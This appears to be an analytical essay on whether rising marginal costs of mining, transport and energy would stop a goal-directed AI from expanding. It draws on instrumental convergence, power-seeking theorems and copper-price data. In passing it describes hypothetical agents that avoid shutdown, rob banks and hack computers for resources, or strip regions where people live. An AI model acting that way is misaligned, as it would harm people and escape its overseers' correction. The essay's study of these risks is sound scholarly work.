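# Rising costs of resource acquisition and the limits of AI expansion

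## Why goal-directed agents are expected to seek resources

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence rest on the assumption that a capable artificial agent would keep acquiring matter, energy and computing power, more or less whatever its goal. An objection from economics is that expansion should stop somewhere, because each further unit of these resources costs more than the one before as good deposits run out, hauls get longer, and mines and power lines need building and upkeep. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make paperclips, and it has used the iron nearest to its factory. It must dig deeper or go further for the next tonne. Even if the rising cost would eventually make it stop, people would care a great deal whether it stopped after mining one hillside or most of the Earth's crust.

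The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example of a paperclip maker in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate a mistake in setting the goals of a superintelligence, his word for an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything. In his example, well-meaning programmers get the goal system wrong, and the resulting machine converts first the whole Earth and then a growing share of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom describes this in one sentence and does not discuss what the iron would cost or why the last tonne would be worth having. The reasoning that makes the story plausible came a few years later.

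### From goals to resources

A goal-directed agent chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) based his argument in *The basic AI drives* on systems of this kind. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a workshop lecture, Omohundro (2009) added that it makes no difference whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Saying that such an agent "wants" something need only mean that it picks the actions it expects to bring that thing about.

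A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives some deliberately odd examples of final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines) or calculating the decimals of pi forever. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any goal could belong to a dim agent or a brilliant one. If he is right, forecasters can infer almost nothing about a machine's final goals from its intelligence, and they need another way to predict its behaviour.

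Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. For example, an agent that counts grains of sand and one that calculates digits of pi could both use more computers. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate achievements would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources.

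In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) uses a chess robot to explain why agents seek resources. The robot's utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting more of both. Because its utility function contains nothing about anyone else, its ways of getting them could include breaking into computers and robbing banks.

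Most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow a better outcome. An agent that maximizes expected utility (the average score of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability) will therefore adopt resource acquisition as a subgoal. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources. The agent also has reason to acquire resources quickly, because it can then use them for longer and because the first to arrive can keep others out. Omohundro expects such systems to explore outer space, since most resources are there. He also lists ways to obtain resources that others already hold, ranging from trade to murder.

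Omohundro calls such a tendency a "drive", meaning that the agent acts on it unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that we wouldn't say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves many human goals. The exception in Omohundro's definition matters more than the term. On one reading of the economist's objection, a high enough price is one of the things that counteract the drive.

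Bostrom thinks a modest stock of resources would not be enough even for a superintelligence without rivals. Such an agent need not have the social motives, such as status and finding mates, that he thinks largely explain why people accumulate wealth far beyond their biological needs. But with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. The agent could use them to run faster and for longer, keep backup systems, or build defences around whatever it values, and he thinks such projects could easily use up more than a planet. He also expects the cost of getting resources from beyond the Earth to fall steeply as technology matures. He allows an exception for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources at low cost or to turn raw matter into useful infrastructure, which may often find it not worthwhile to add to their stock.

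### Cost is already in the argument

Omohundro already uses the economist's marginal reasoning in his "resource balance principle". A rational system divides its resources among its parts so that a little more given to any one part would add the same amount to expected utility. If extra memory would help the chess robot more than extra processors, the robot shifts resources from processors to memory until the advantage is gone. Omohundro applies the rule inside the system, but it extends easily to acquiring resources from outside. Mining also uses steel and energy, so an agent that balances memory against processors has the same reason to balance mining iron against making paperclips from the iron it has.

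The usual explanation of why a paperclip maker would be dangerous also relies on opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by not putting something to its next best use. In an exchange about AI risk published by the economics website Econlib (2016), one side explains instrumental convergence by saying that the machine need not hate people, but they consist of atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving them alive has an opportunity cost in forgone paperclips. The same reasoning applies to deep iron. Raising a tonne of ore has an opportunity cost if the machinery and energy it uses would have made more paperclips elsewhere.

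The formal work on this subject relies rather heavily on the assumption that information and resources are free. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites a 1966 theorem of Good's, which states that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The paper finds some support for a similar claim about all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power, which make an agent more effective at whatever ends it sets itself and so, in one sense, more powerful. It notes that the link is looser for these resources, because the assumption that they help with any end is quite idealized.

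*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that if an agent gains new feasible plans, gives up nothing to get them, and can still carry out every old plan with the same value, the best result it can expect will not get worse. Little else follows from having more options alone. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response, and the calculation should include these effects. The paper concludes only that resources can have instrumental value for some objectives in some environments, which is a much weaker claim than the paperclip story needs.

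### Three claims about pursuit

How much weaker becomes clearer with a distinction that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws. He pulls apart the two steps in Bostrom's definition and adds a further claim that arguments for catastrophe require. His wording is about "several values", so that it takes in power and survival too. For resources alone, the claims are these:

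- Goal Realization: more resources would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue resources.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue resources to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

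Goal Realization is about goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, who may have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Pursuit also does not specify how much of a resource agents will seek. Thorstad very much hopes to get his monthly pay, but far fewer people seek great wealth at serious expense to others, and very few try to rule the world.

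Thorstad argues that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds only if agents are drastically misaligned. They might give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value their own goals so much that an achievable level of success outweighs it. He doubts that anyone has shown that developers will build and release such agents. Some of his evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question reveals little about what a far more capable system would do with real tools. His argument that the misalignment would have to be drastic does not depend on this evidence.

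Thorstad raises the same point against a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward, and its power is roughly how well it could expect to do across the reward functions it might have. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so it leaves the fewest options. Turner and colleagues prove that if one region of the model offers at least the options of another, then at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour the first region as favour the second. Agents in the model therefore tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that sufficiently far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else. Thorstad replies that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake.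 One could add that the model, as Thorstad presents it, has no separate penalty for moving between states, so it is hard to see how anyone could use it to work out how much an agent would give up for more options.

The rising-cost objection is aimed at Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and is compatible with the weaker claims. Its proponents can accept that iron helps with making paperclips and that the agent will dig for it, but they deny that the agent will dig until nothing is left for people. Thorstad holds back from the bank because he has scruples. The economist's paperclip maker may have none, but it leaves the deep iron where it is because fetching it would use up more paperclips than it would yield. The objection is attractive because, if it works, it would cover the single-minded agent, to which an appeal to competing values does not apply.

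### The objection as five premises

The marginal cost of a resource is the cost of acquiring the next unit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the paperclip maker counts every cost in steel, including the steel it could have made with the energy it spends. Each of the first nine tonnes takes 10 kilograms to acquire. The tenth lies deeper and takes 900 kilograms, and the eleventh takes 1,100. The average cost over all eleven tonnes is only 190 kilograms, but acquiring the eleventh leaves the agent 100 kilograms worse off. A low average therefore doesn't answer the objection, which is about the cost of the next tonne. In the paper with the paperclip story, Bostrom applies the same idea to software. He writes that once the first artificial mind exists, the marginal cost of another copy is near zero, "hardware aside", but the objection is about the cost of that hardware.

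The marginal value of a resource is how much the next unit helps the agent achieve its goals. For the paperclip maker, this value is constant because each tonne of steel makes as many clips as the last. It presumably falls for the chess robot, since a tenth tutor teaches it less than the first did. Some goals require only a limited amount of any resource.

No single text states the whole objection, so it has to be pieced together. It seems to need these premises:

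1. The marginal cost of resources rises with the amount that the agent holds.
2. The marginal value of resources does not rise as fast.
3. The two therefore meet at a finite amount.
4. The agent stops there.
5. That amount is small enough to matter for human safety.

People who reject the objection need not all reject the same premise. Premise 1 is a claim about ore, distance and machinery, and Bostrom's forecast of falling costs contradicts it for an agent with mature technology. His exception for agents without such technology comes close to granting premise 4 in their case. Premise 2 depends on the goal, and the paperclip maker easily satisfies it if premise 1 holds, because its marginal value does not rise. A cost can rise forever and still stay below a fixed value, so although premise 3 looks like plain arithmetic, the first two premises may need to specify how fast costs rise. Premise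 4 requires only that the agent compare costs with gains, and Omohundro's reasons for expecting it to seek resources already assume that it does. Premise 4 is less secure if taking the iron brings some further advantage, such as keeping it from a rival.

Only premise 5 connects the argument to safety, and the other premises don't support it. A "finite" expansion could cover a hillside, a continent or a galaxy. Bostrom's paperclip maker uses up the whole Earth before it turns to space. If rising costs stopped it somewhere around Mars, premises 1 to 4 would all be true of it, even though the Earth would already be used up.

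## When a rising cost would stop an agent from expanding

The objection's first four premises apply a rule that economists use for any firm deciding how much to produce. An agent should keep acquiring a resource as long as the next unit adds more to its goals than it takes away, and stop once marginal cost has risen to equal marginal value. The paperclip maker therefore digs up a tonne of iron if doing so uses 900 kilograms of steel, but not if it uses 1,100. The steel it used to extract earlier tonnes doesn't affect the decision, because stopping would not recover it.

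An agent that applied the rule to one tonne at a time could stop too early. Suppose a layer of hard rock raises the cost of the eleventh tonne to 1,100 kilograms, but the fifty tonnes just below the rock cost only 10 kilograms each. The agent would lose 100 kilograms on the eleventh tonne and gain 49,500 on the next fifty, so a competent planner would dig through the rock. Stopping where cost first reaches value is right only if the tonnes beyond that point wouldn't make up the loss.

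### The currency of the cost

The rule compares a cost with a value, so both have to be in the same unit. For the paperclip maker that unit is steel, and the net yield of a source is the steel the agent gets out of the ground minus the steel it uses to do so. If the agent spends only the resource it is acquiring, and has no other use for that resource, it continues as long as the next source has a positive net yield, regardless of how much it wants paperclips.

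An agent that values each extra tonne of steel less than the last does not stop expanding any sooner, provided an extra tonne always has some value to it. Let R(n) be the net steel the agent has after n sources, and U(R) be how much it values that steel. If U always rises with R, however slowly, then U is highest at whatever n makes R highest. In calculus terms, the slope of U with respect to n is U′(R) × R′(n), and since U′(R) is always positive, the slope is zero only where R′(n) is zero. The steel used in mining falls in value along with the steel it produces, so an agent that uses 900 kilograms to mine a tonne still benefits from the extra 100 kilograms.

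This assumes the agent knows what each source will yield. It also excludes goals that can be fully achieved with a finite amount of steel, because U is flat beyond that amount.

Diminishing value does matter when the agent loses something other than the resource it gains, such as time, safety or progress on its other goals. Suppose a mine uses up no steel, only machine time that the agent wanted for another project, and the agent counts the loss from the nth source as 0.01n. If the steel from each source is worth 1 to it, it stops at the hundredth source. If the steel from the nth source is worth only 1/n, the same losses stop it at the tenth, where the loss and the value are both 0.1.

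Thorstad avoids a cost of this sort when he passes up the bank robbery. The philosopher Gallow gives another example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Like Thorstad, he concludes that usefulness alone doesn't determine what an agent will pursue. That also depends on the costs and risks of the pursuit and on the agent's alternatives.

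People have replied to Gallow that these costs will be much lower for a superintelligence, so it will be more willing to accept them. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so any claim that the costs are low assumes something about the agent's desires. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence, should be wary of such assumptions. This seems right for time, risk and competing goals, but it is less convincing for steel. The amount of steel a mine uses up per tonne of iron depends on geology and machinery, and better machinery reduces it whatever the agent wants. The agent's desires still determine whether it counts anything besides steel as a cost.

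Biologists have a similar problem with animals, which give up several different things at once to get food. In *Interactions between multi-species marine predator aggregations and the energy landscape*, the stopping rule for a predator feeding on a patch of prey is H = C + P + MOC. H is the rate of catching food at which the predator should leave. C stands for the energy it uses, P for the risk that something eats it, and MOC for missed opportunities, such as mates or a better patch, all expressed as harvest rates. C, for example, is the catch rate that would make it worth staying despite the energy used. Once all three are on that scale, the animal's problem has the same form as the paperclip maker's.

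Foraging animals leave food behind. In *Foraging under uniform risk from different types of predators*, researchers mixed 0.2 grams of millet into 400 millilitres of sand at each of 25 feeding stations, so that the seeds became harder to find as an animal ate. The animals took at most 30 per cent of the food. They may have been full, but researchers use the density of leftover seed in experiments of this design to measure the return at which a forager gives up.

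Missed opportunities elsewhere limit how long an animal feeds in one place, but this limit doesn't apply as easily to an artificial agent. In *Bust economics*, dunnarts (small marsupials) could choose between trays holding three, six or nine mealworms. As a dunnart empties one tray, the others become more attractive, so it has a reason to leave before the food runs out. It has to choose because it can feed at only one tray at a time, and the dunnarts in the study had two hours. An agent that can build a second drill can mine two deposits, if each would return at least the resources a drill requires. A richer iron deposit elsewhere then affects only which one it mines first, unless mining the poorer one would tie up something the agent can't make more of.

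### Three cost curves

The stopping condition doesn't guarantee that the agent ever stops. If every source yields one unit and its cost is in the same units, the marginal value is always 1, and the number of sources the agent takes depends entirely on how the cost rises.

| Cost of the nth source | Cost of the 100th source | Where the agent stops | Total net yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01n | 1 | at 100 sources | about 50 |
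| 0.005n | 0.5 | at 200 sources | about 100 |
| 1 − 1/(n+1) | about 0.99 | never | grows slowly, without limit |

If the nth source costs 0.01n, the hundredth costs exactly what it yields, and the next would lose the agent 0.01. The hundred sources bring in 100 units and cost 50.5, for a net yield of 49.5. If technology halves the cost of every source, the agent continues to the two hundredth and ends up with a net yield of about 100.

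With a cost of 1 − 1/(n+1), the first source costs a half, the second two thirds and the third three quarters. Each costs more than the one before, as the objection requires. But the cost approaches 1 without reaching it, so the nth source always leaves the agent with 1/(n+1) of a unit. These gains add up to 4.2 units after a hundred sources and 13.4 after a million, and the total grows without limit. The agent never has a reason to stop, and if the number of sources is finite, it takes them all.

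A rising cost therefore limits expansion only if it exceeds the value of the resources the agent would gain. In the case where the agent never stops expanding, premises 1 and 2 are true but premise 3 is false, so anyone defending the objection has to say how high the cost rises.

The agent that never stops also nets the least of the three from any given number of sources. It must use about 33,600 sources to net 10 units, while the agent with a cost of 0.01n nets that much from its first eleven. People who live on top of the sources care about how many the agent uses, and its net yield is a poor guide to that number.

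This example is rather fragile, however, because the agent's margin becomes so thin that any small extra charge would end the expansion. If every source also cost a flat 0.001 units, say for keeping records, the total cost would pass 1 just after source 999. With a cost of 0.01n, the same charge would move the stopping point only from the hundredth source to the ninety-ninth. Real costs seem unlikely to approach the value of a unit forever without reaching it. A cost that levels off well below that value, at 0.6 for instance, is a more believable reason for an agent never to stop, and small charges would not change that outcome. How the costs of real ores and fuels behave is an empirical question.

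### Moving along a supply curve and shifting it

A supply curve gives the marginal cost of a resource at each quantity, with technology held fixed. An agent that goes from its fiftieth source to its sixtieth moves along the curve. A machine that makes every source cheaper shifts the whole curve down, as in the change from 0.01n to 0.005n.

An economist who warns that the next tonne lies deeper is describing a movement along the cost curve, while Bostrom's forecast that costs will fall as technology matures describes a shift of the curve, so they can both be right. Suppose the nth source costs 0.01n and an agent has used a hundred, so the next would cost 1.01. If a better drill then halves all costs, the next source costs 0.505 and is worth digging again. The agent extracts more at a lower cost, even though the curve slopes upwards both before and after the invention. Premise 1 is therefore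 compatible with a record of falling prices and doesn't show that prices will rise.

The point at which an agent stops expanding depends on its technology, which it can often change. If each source yields one unit and the nth source costs c × n units, the agent stops at 1/c sources and nets about 1/(2c) units. Halving c doubles both figures. Ten halvings from c = 0.01 raise the limit from 100 sources to about 102,400.

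The same formula gives the most that the agent would spend on research to halve its acquisition costs. Before it starts digging, a first halving is worth 50 units, because it raises the net yield from about 50 to about 100. The next is worth 100 and the one after that 200. (If the agent waits until it has used its first hundred sources, the first halving is worth only about 25, since the next hundred yield 100 units and cost about 75.) A first halving that took 60 units of research would not be worthwhile alone, but two halvings at 60 each would take 120 and bring in 150. So a cost that would stop an agent with fixed technology also gives an agent that can do research a reason to improve its technology. The supply curve does not show whether the cost of that research rises faster than its value.

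Research is a one-off cost, which the agent incurs once however many sources it uses. Such a cost can affect whether the agent starts expanding, but where it stops depends on marginal costs. Suppose that, with sources costing 0.01n, the agent must first build a railway for 30 units. It still stops at the hundredth source, with a net yield of about 20. If the railway costs 60 units, the agent never starts. Once it has built the railway, it has the same reason to go on to the hundredth source as if the railway had been free.

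An enormous upfront cost for mines, power lines or launch sites is therefore weak evidence that an agent would expand only a little. The cost may keep the agent from starting, but it doesn't change how far the agent will expand if it does start. Infrastructure limits the extent of an expansion when the agent has to keep adding to it, for example by laying new track to each new deposit, because the cost of each addition is part of the marginal cost.

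### What the formal results assume about cost

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, expressed Omohundro's argument for resource-seeking mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent has allocated to it. Each action changes the region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total utility.

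The theorems depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch". This is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources that the agent put in, and at least one action brings in something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Now take a region to which the agent is indifferent, in the sense that its utility doesn't depend on what happens there. Their main theorem applies if the region contains a cheap lunch that meets three conditions:

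- It uses only resources that the agent's plan for the other regions leaves spare.
- What it produces, after subtracting what went in, supplies what the plan for the other regions needs.
- That plan does better than anything the agent could achieve in the other regions without the extra resources.

If all of these hold, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

The theorem therefore assumes that acquiring resources returns at least as much as it uses. The paperclip maker's tonne that takes 900 kilograms to dig up meets this condition if digging is a single action, because the 900 kilograms come back with another 100, but the tonne that takes 1,100 does not. The formal condition is stricter than a positive net yield over the life of a project, since each action has to return its inputs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take a lot of energy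 to make and return it later. By their own definition, the panels qualify only if a single step of the model is long enough for the panels to return that energy. Each action also has to return the same kinds of resources it used, so a mine that burns diesel to raise iron fails unless it also replaces the diesel, however much iron it produces.

The theorem also shows only that the agent takes something from the region in every optimal plan, and one productive action is enough to satisfy this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares go further when they write that an indifferent agent will strip a region "whenever doing so yields net resources". One could close some of the gap by treating each deposit as a separate region and applying the theorem to each in turn. The result is roughly the economist's rule, because the agent then takes each deposit that repays its inputs and whose surplus it can still use.

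In their worked example, the "Bit Universe", every region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which yields a unit of energy and ruins the bit for good, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. As long as the other regions start with enough 0s to rewrite, the agent burns all the bits in a region it doesn't care about, or all but one. But burning a bit takes no energy, and the last bit is as easy to burn as the first, so the example isn't evidence about what happens when acquiring resources gets harder. If burning the nth bit took 0.01n units of energy, an agent facing a region of a thousand bits would burn about a hundred and leave the rest.

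Benson-Tilsen and Soares do discuss cost in the case of the Earth. They say that anyone who claims an indifferent superintelligence would leave people alone has to argue that the resources where people live are not worth the cost of getting them. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average around 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. However, these figures don't subtract the cost of collecting the energy. They also point out that humans have readily gained a surplus from the biosphere, which is better evidence because a surplus is a net yield. But that surplus comes from the sources people have chosen to use so far, and whether an agent would stop expanding depends on the net yield of the next source.

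They add that it isn't enough to point to richer sources elsewhere, such as sunlight in the asteroid belt, because the agent could use both those and the Earth, as with the second drill. This holds in their model partly because only the final state counts, so a plan that takes a million steps is as good as one that takes ten if both end in the same place. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model with utility added up over all the steps, so delay lowers the total. An agent in enough of a hurry may gain nothing from acquiring resources. Gallow imagines one whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would only delay it.

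A further theorem covers agents that care somewhat about the region. If the most such an agent could lose from any change there is some amount of utility, d, it will still take resources from the region if it can use them to gain more than d elsewhere. This loss of utility is separate from the energy or steel the agent would use. Thorstad argues that designers could make d large. In the Bit Universe, they would only need to give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then prefer to move resources into it.

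Thorstad also suggests giving the agent a bounded utility function, which can't rise above some ceiling however much the agent gains. Whether this helps depends on what the designers bound. If they bound the agent's total utility, so that it still rises but ever more slowly, the ranking of outcomes that are certain stays the same, for the same reason that diminishing value didn't change the paperclip maker's stopping point. If they instead bound what each of the other regions can contribute, gains in those regions add less utility while the loss in the human region keeps its full weight, so the agent may stop sooner.

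The result about free options in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* can be written as an inequality. Let Π₁ be the set of plans that an agent can carry out now, and Π₂ a larger set that includes all of them. Let V*(Π) be the best expected value available from a set of plans Π (strictly, the least upper bound on those values). If the old plans keep their values and remain available "without additional cost", then V*(Π₂) ≥ V*(Π₁). If getting the larger set instead lowers the value of every plan by c, the agent gains only if V*(Π₂) − V*(Π₁) is greater than c. This is the earlier stopping condition applied to a single acquisition.

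The inequality does apply to an offer, though not to the purchase itself. A chance to buy iron at 1,100 kilograms of steel a tonne can't hurt the paperclip maker, because it can decline. (Gallow would add that even a longer menu has a drawback, since the agent has to spend time deliberating over it.)

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares two positions by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent could bring about from each. It shows that if one position extends that range in every direction, almost any agent that maximizes expected utility will give up something or run some risk to reach it. Real choices will rarely if ever meet this condition, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Even when the condition holds, the amount an agent would give up can be arbitrarily small. An agent that would give up only one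 paperclip for a power station is consistent with the result, so forecasters can't use it to predict whether rising costs would stop an agent from expanding.

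## Depletion, transport and infrastructure on Earth

The history of mining provides some evidence on premise 1, that the marginal cost of resources rises with the amount an agent holds. Copper ores mined today contain less than a tenth as much metal per tonne as those mined in Cornwall in the 1770s. Raw materials have also become more expensive since 1900, but by much less than the decline in copper ores would suggest.

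### Why the next tonne might cost more

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the economist David Ricardo (1817) pointed out that mines, like farmland, differ in quality. People cultivate the most fertile and best situated land first. When they turn to worse land, Ricardo argued, the price of produce rises because the crop takes more labour to grow and bring to market. Owners of the better land can then charge rent, which he considered an effect of the high price, not a cause of it. The paperclip maker pays no rent on iron it takes, but it has the same reason as a farmer to start with the best sites, so its supply curve ranks deposits by the resources needed to obtain each tonne of iron.

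People don't know about every deposit in advance. S&P Global, a market-data company, attributes a 2022 pause in the decline of copper grades to new high-grade deposits coming into production, including Kamoa-Kakula in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Late discoveries like these can lower costs for a while. An agent with better surveys would have lower costs overall, but its costs might rise more steadily than people's have, because it would follow Ricardo's order more closely.

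Prices can also rise when every tonne is equally easy to dig. The economist Harold Hotelling argued in 1931 that the owner of an exhaustible stock has to choose between selling now and later. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009) states his rule that, in a competitive market, the net price (the market price minus marginal cost) must rise at the rate of interest. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* gives an example that ignores extraction costs, in which oil sells for $100 today, owners expect $110 next year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Owners do better by waiting, so they hold oil back until today's price reaches about $105. With extraction costs included, the market price rises more slowly. If oil sells for $100 and extraction costs stay at $80, the net price of $20 doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent interest,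 but the market price rises only to $120.

Hotelling's rule supports the economist's objection less than one might expect. For an agent that owns all the iron, the scarcity charge on a tonne used now is the opportunity cost of not having that tonne later. The charge can lead the agent to use the iron more slowly, but it exists only because the agent expects to want the iron eventually. The charge may also be small in practice. In *Hotelling Takedown*, Giberson reports a 2011 paper in which Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro question whether scarcity makes up much of the price of oil and coal.

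Poorer ore has a more direct effect. The grade of an ore is the share of its weight that is metal. A mine that recovers all the copper from ore of grade g has to handle 1/g tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, and the energy for digging and grinding grows roughly in proportion to that tonnage. Halving the grade from 12 to 6 per cent adds about 8 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper, while halving it from 0.56 to 0.28 per cent adds about 179 tonnes.

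Transport costs rise more slowly. If deposits lie evenly across a plain, the number within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so a factory that needs a hundred times as many deposits has to haul material from ten times as far away. Transport costs on Earth are also limited, because no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart over the surface. An agent that can build factories with few resources could also put one beside the distant deposits. If its goal doesn't depend on where the paperclips are, it doesn't need to ship them.

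Maintaining roads and power lines doesn't necessarily raise marginal cost. Suppose the agent replaces a twentieth of its network every year. A network ten times as large needs ten times the repairs, but if it also serves ten times as many mines, the repairs per mine stay the same. Repairs per mine rise only if each new mine needs more road and cable than the last, or if harsher terrain wears out the network faster.

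Coordination may be a bigger problem. If every site has to communicate with every other, ten sites need 45 links and a hundred need 4,950, and the hundredth site alone adds 99. If each site reports to one central office, the hundredth adds a single link. The burden of coordination therefore depends a good deal on how the agent organises the work.

### Copper grades and commodity prices

Arizona Geology (2012), a blog, summarises a long series on copper that Phillip Crowson compiled for *Mining Magazine*. AME, an industry consultancy, gives a more recent figure from its database of the world's mines. The last column below is 1/g, which assumes the mine recovers all the copper.

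| Place and date | Copper grade | Ore per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Cornwall, 1770s | 12.17% | 8 tonnes |
| Michigan, 1900 | 2.61% | 38 tonnes |
| World, 2000 | 0.85% | 118 tonnes |
| World, 2008 | 0.77% | 130 tonnes |
| World, 2023 | 0.56% | 179 tonnes |

The data don't form a single continuous series, because the early figures come from particular mining districts and Crowson warns of many gaps where companies kept their numbers private. The overall trend is still hard to dispute. Between the 1770s and 2008, the amount of ore needed for a tonne of copper grew about sixteenfold, or 1.2 per cent a year. Miners would have had to cut the cost of handling each tonne of ore at about that rate just to keep falling grades from making copper more expensive.

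The average grade depends partly on which ore miners choose to dig, so a fall doesn't by itself show that the rich ore has run out. Better machinery can make poor ore worth mining, which lowers the average grade even while costs are falling. According to S&P Global, mines under pressure from low metal prices sometimes take their richest ore first, which raises the grade for a time but leaves poorer ore for later. AME attributes the decline since 2005 mainly to poorer ore at some of the largest old mines and the opening of new low-grade ones. It expects the average to hold at around 0.56 per cent for the next five years.

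Extending the trend into the future is riskier still. *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* (2023) plots the average grade of all copper mined so far against the total tonnage. The points from 1959 onwards, which cover 85 per cent of all copper ever mined, lie almost exactly on a straight line. Yet the paper finds that using this line to estimate how much copper people will ever recover gives implausibly low totals. The line fits past data closely, but the supply curve need not stay straight in the future.

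Jacks (2019), however, found in *From Boom to Bust* that commodity prices, adjusted for inflation, have risen modestly since 1950, with long cycles and short booms and busts around the trend. His later update covers 42 commodities. Weighting them by the value of their production in 1975, he estimates that real prices rose 41 per cent between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28 per cent a year, and 16 per cent between 1975 and 2023.

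The estimated rise depends heavily on the weights and the end date. *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end* reports on an earlier edition, which weighted commodities by the value of their production in 2011 and found a rise of 252 per cent since 1900. Even that is only about a three-and-a-half-fold increase in more than a century. Both estimates fit premise 1 better than the idea that raw materials keep getting cheaper, but neither suggests that mining will soon become too expensive to be worthwhile.

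### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known test of whether scarcity raises prices was a bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted disaster from population growth. In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 he bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals fell in real price, the basket as a whole by about 58 per cent, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

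Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, calculated the outcome of the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5 per cent. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. In the published version, Kiel et al. (2010) added a year of data and found that the decade to 2008 would have been his best.

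Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, and the choice of decade clearly did matter. But most of their periods overlap, so the 98 bets provide only about ten separate decades of evidence. Ehrlich's average return in their calculation is also modest, at about 1 per cent a year. They mention an earlier study by McClintick and Emmett, in which Simon would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins and would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

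Neither man could have settled premise 1 this way. Kiel and colleagues point out that a market price also reflects business cycles, cartels, speculation and changes in demand. Even with these held constant, prices could have fallen while premise 1 was true, because better methods can lower the supply curve faster than miners move up it.

### Energy spent on getting energy

An agent that counts its costs in energy would learn more from the energy return on energy invested, the energy a source delivers divided by the energy needed to obtain it. Economists and engineers often shorten this to EROI. The share left over is 1 − 1/EROI:

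- an EROI of 50 leaves 98 per cent of the energy for other uses
- an EROI of 10 leaves 90 per cent
- an EROI of 2 leaves half
- an EROI of 1 leaves nothing.

A fall in energy return on investment (EROI) from 50 to 10 only slightly reduces the share of acquired energy that an agent has left after powering the acquisition, while a fall from 3 to 1.5 halves that share. An agent that uses only energy to acquire energy would stop adding sources when the next one has an EROI of 1, however high the average EROI.

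EROI estimates for the same fuel can differ widely depending on which steps the analyst includes. Suppose an oil company uses 5 units of energy to pump out 100. The EROI at the well is 20. If refining and delivery use another 15 units, the EROI of the petrol a driver buys is only 5. People who compare oil with solar power can reverse the ranking by measuring oil at the well and solar power at the socket.

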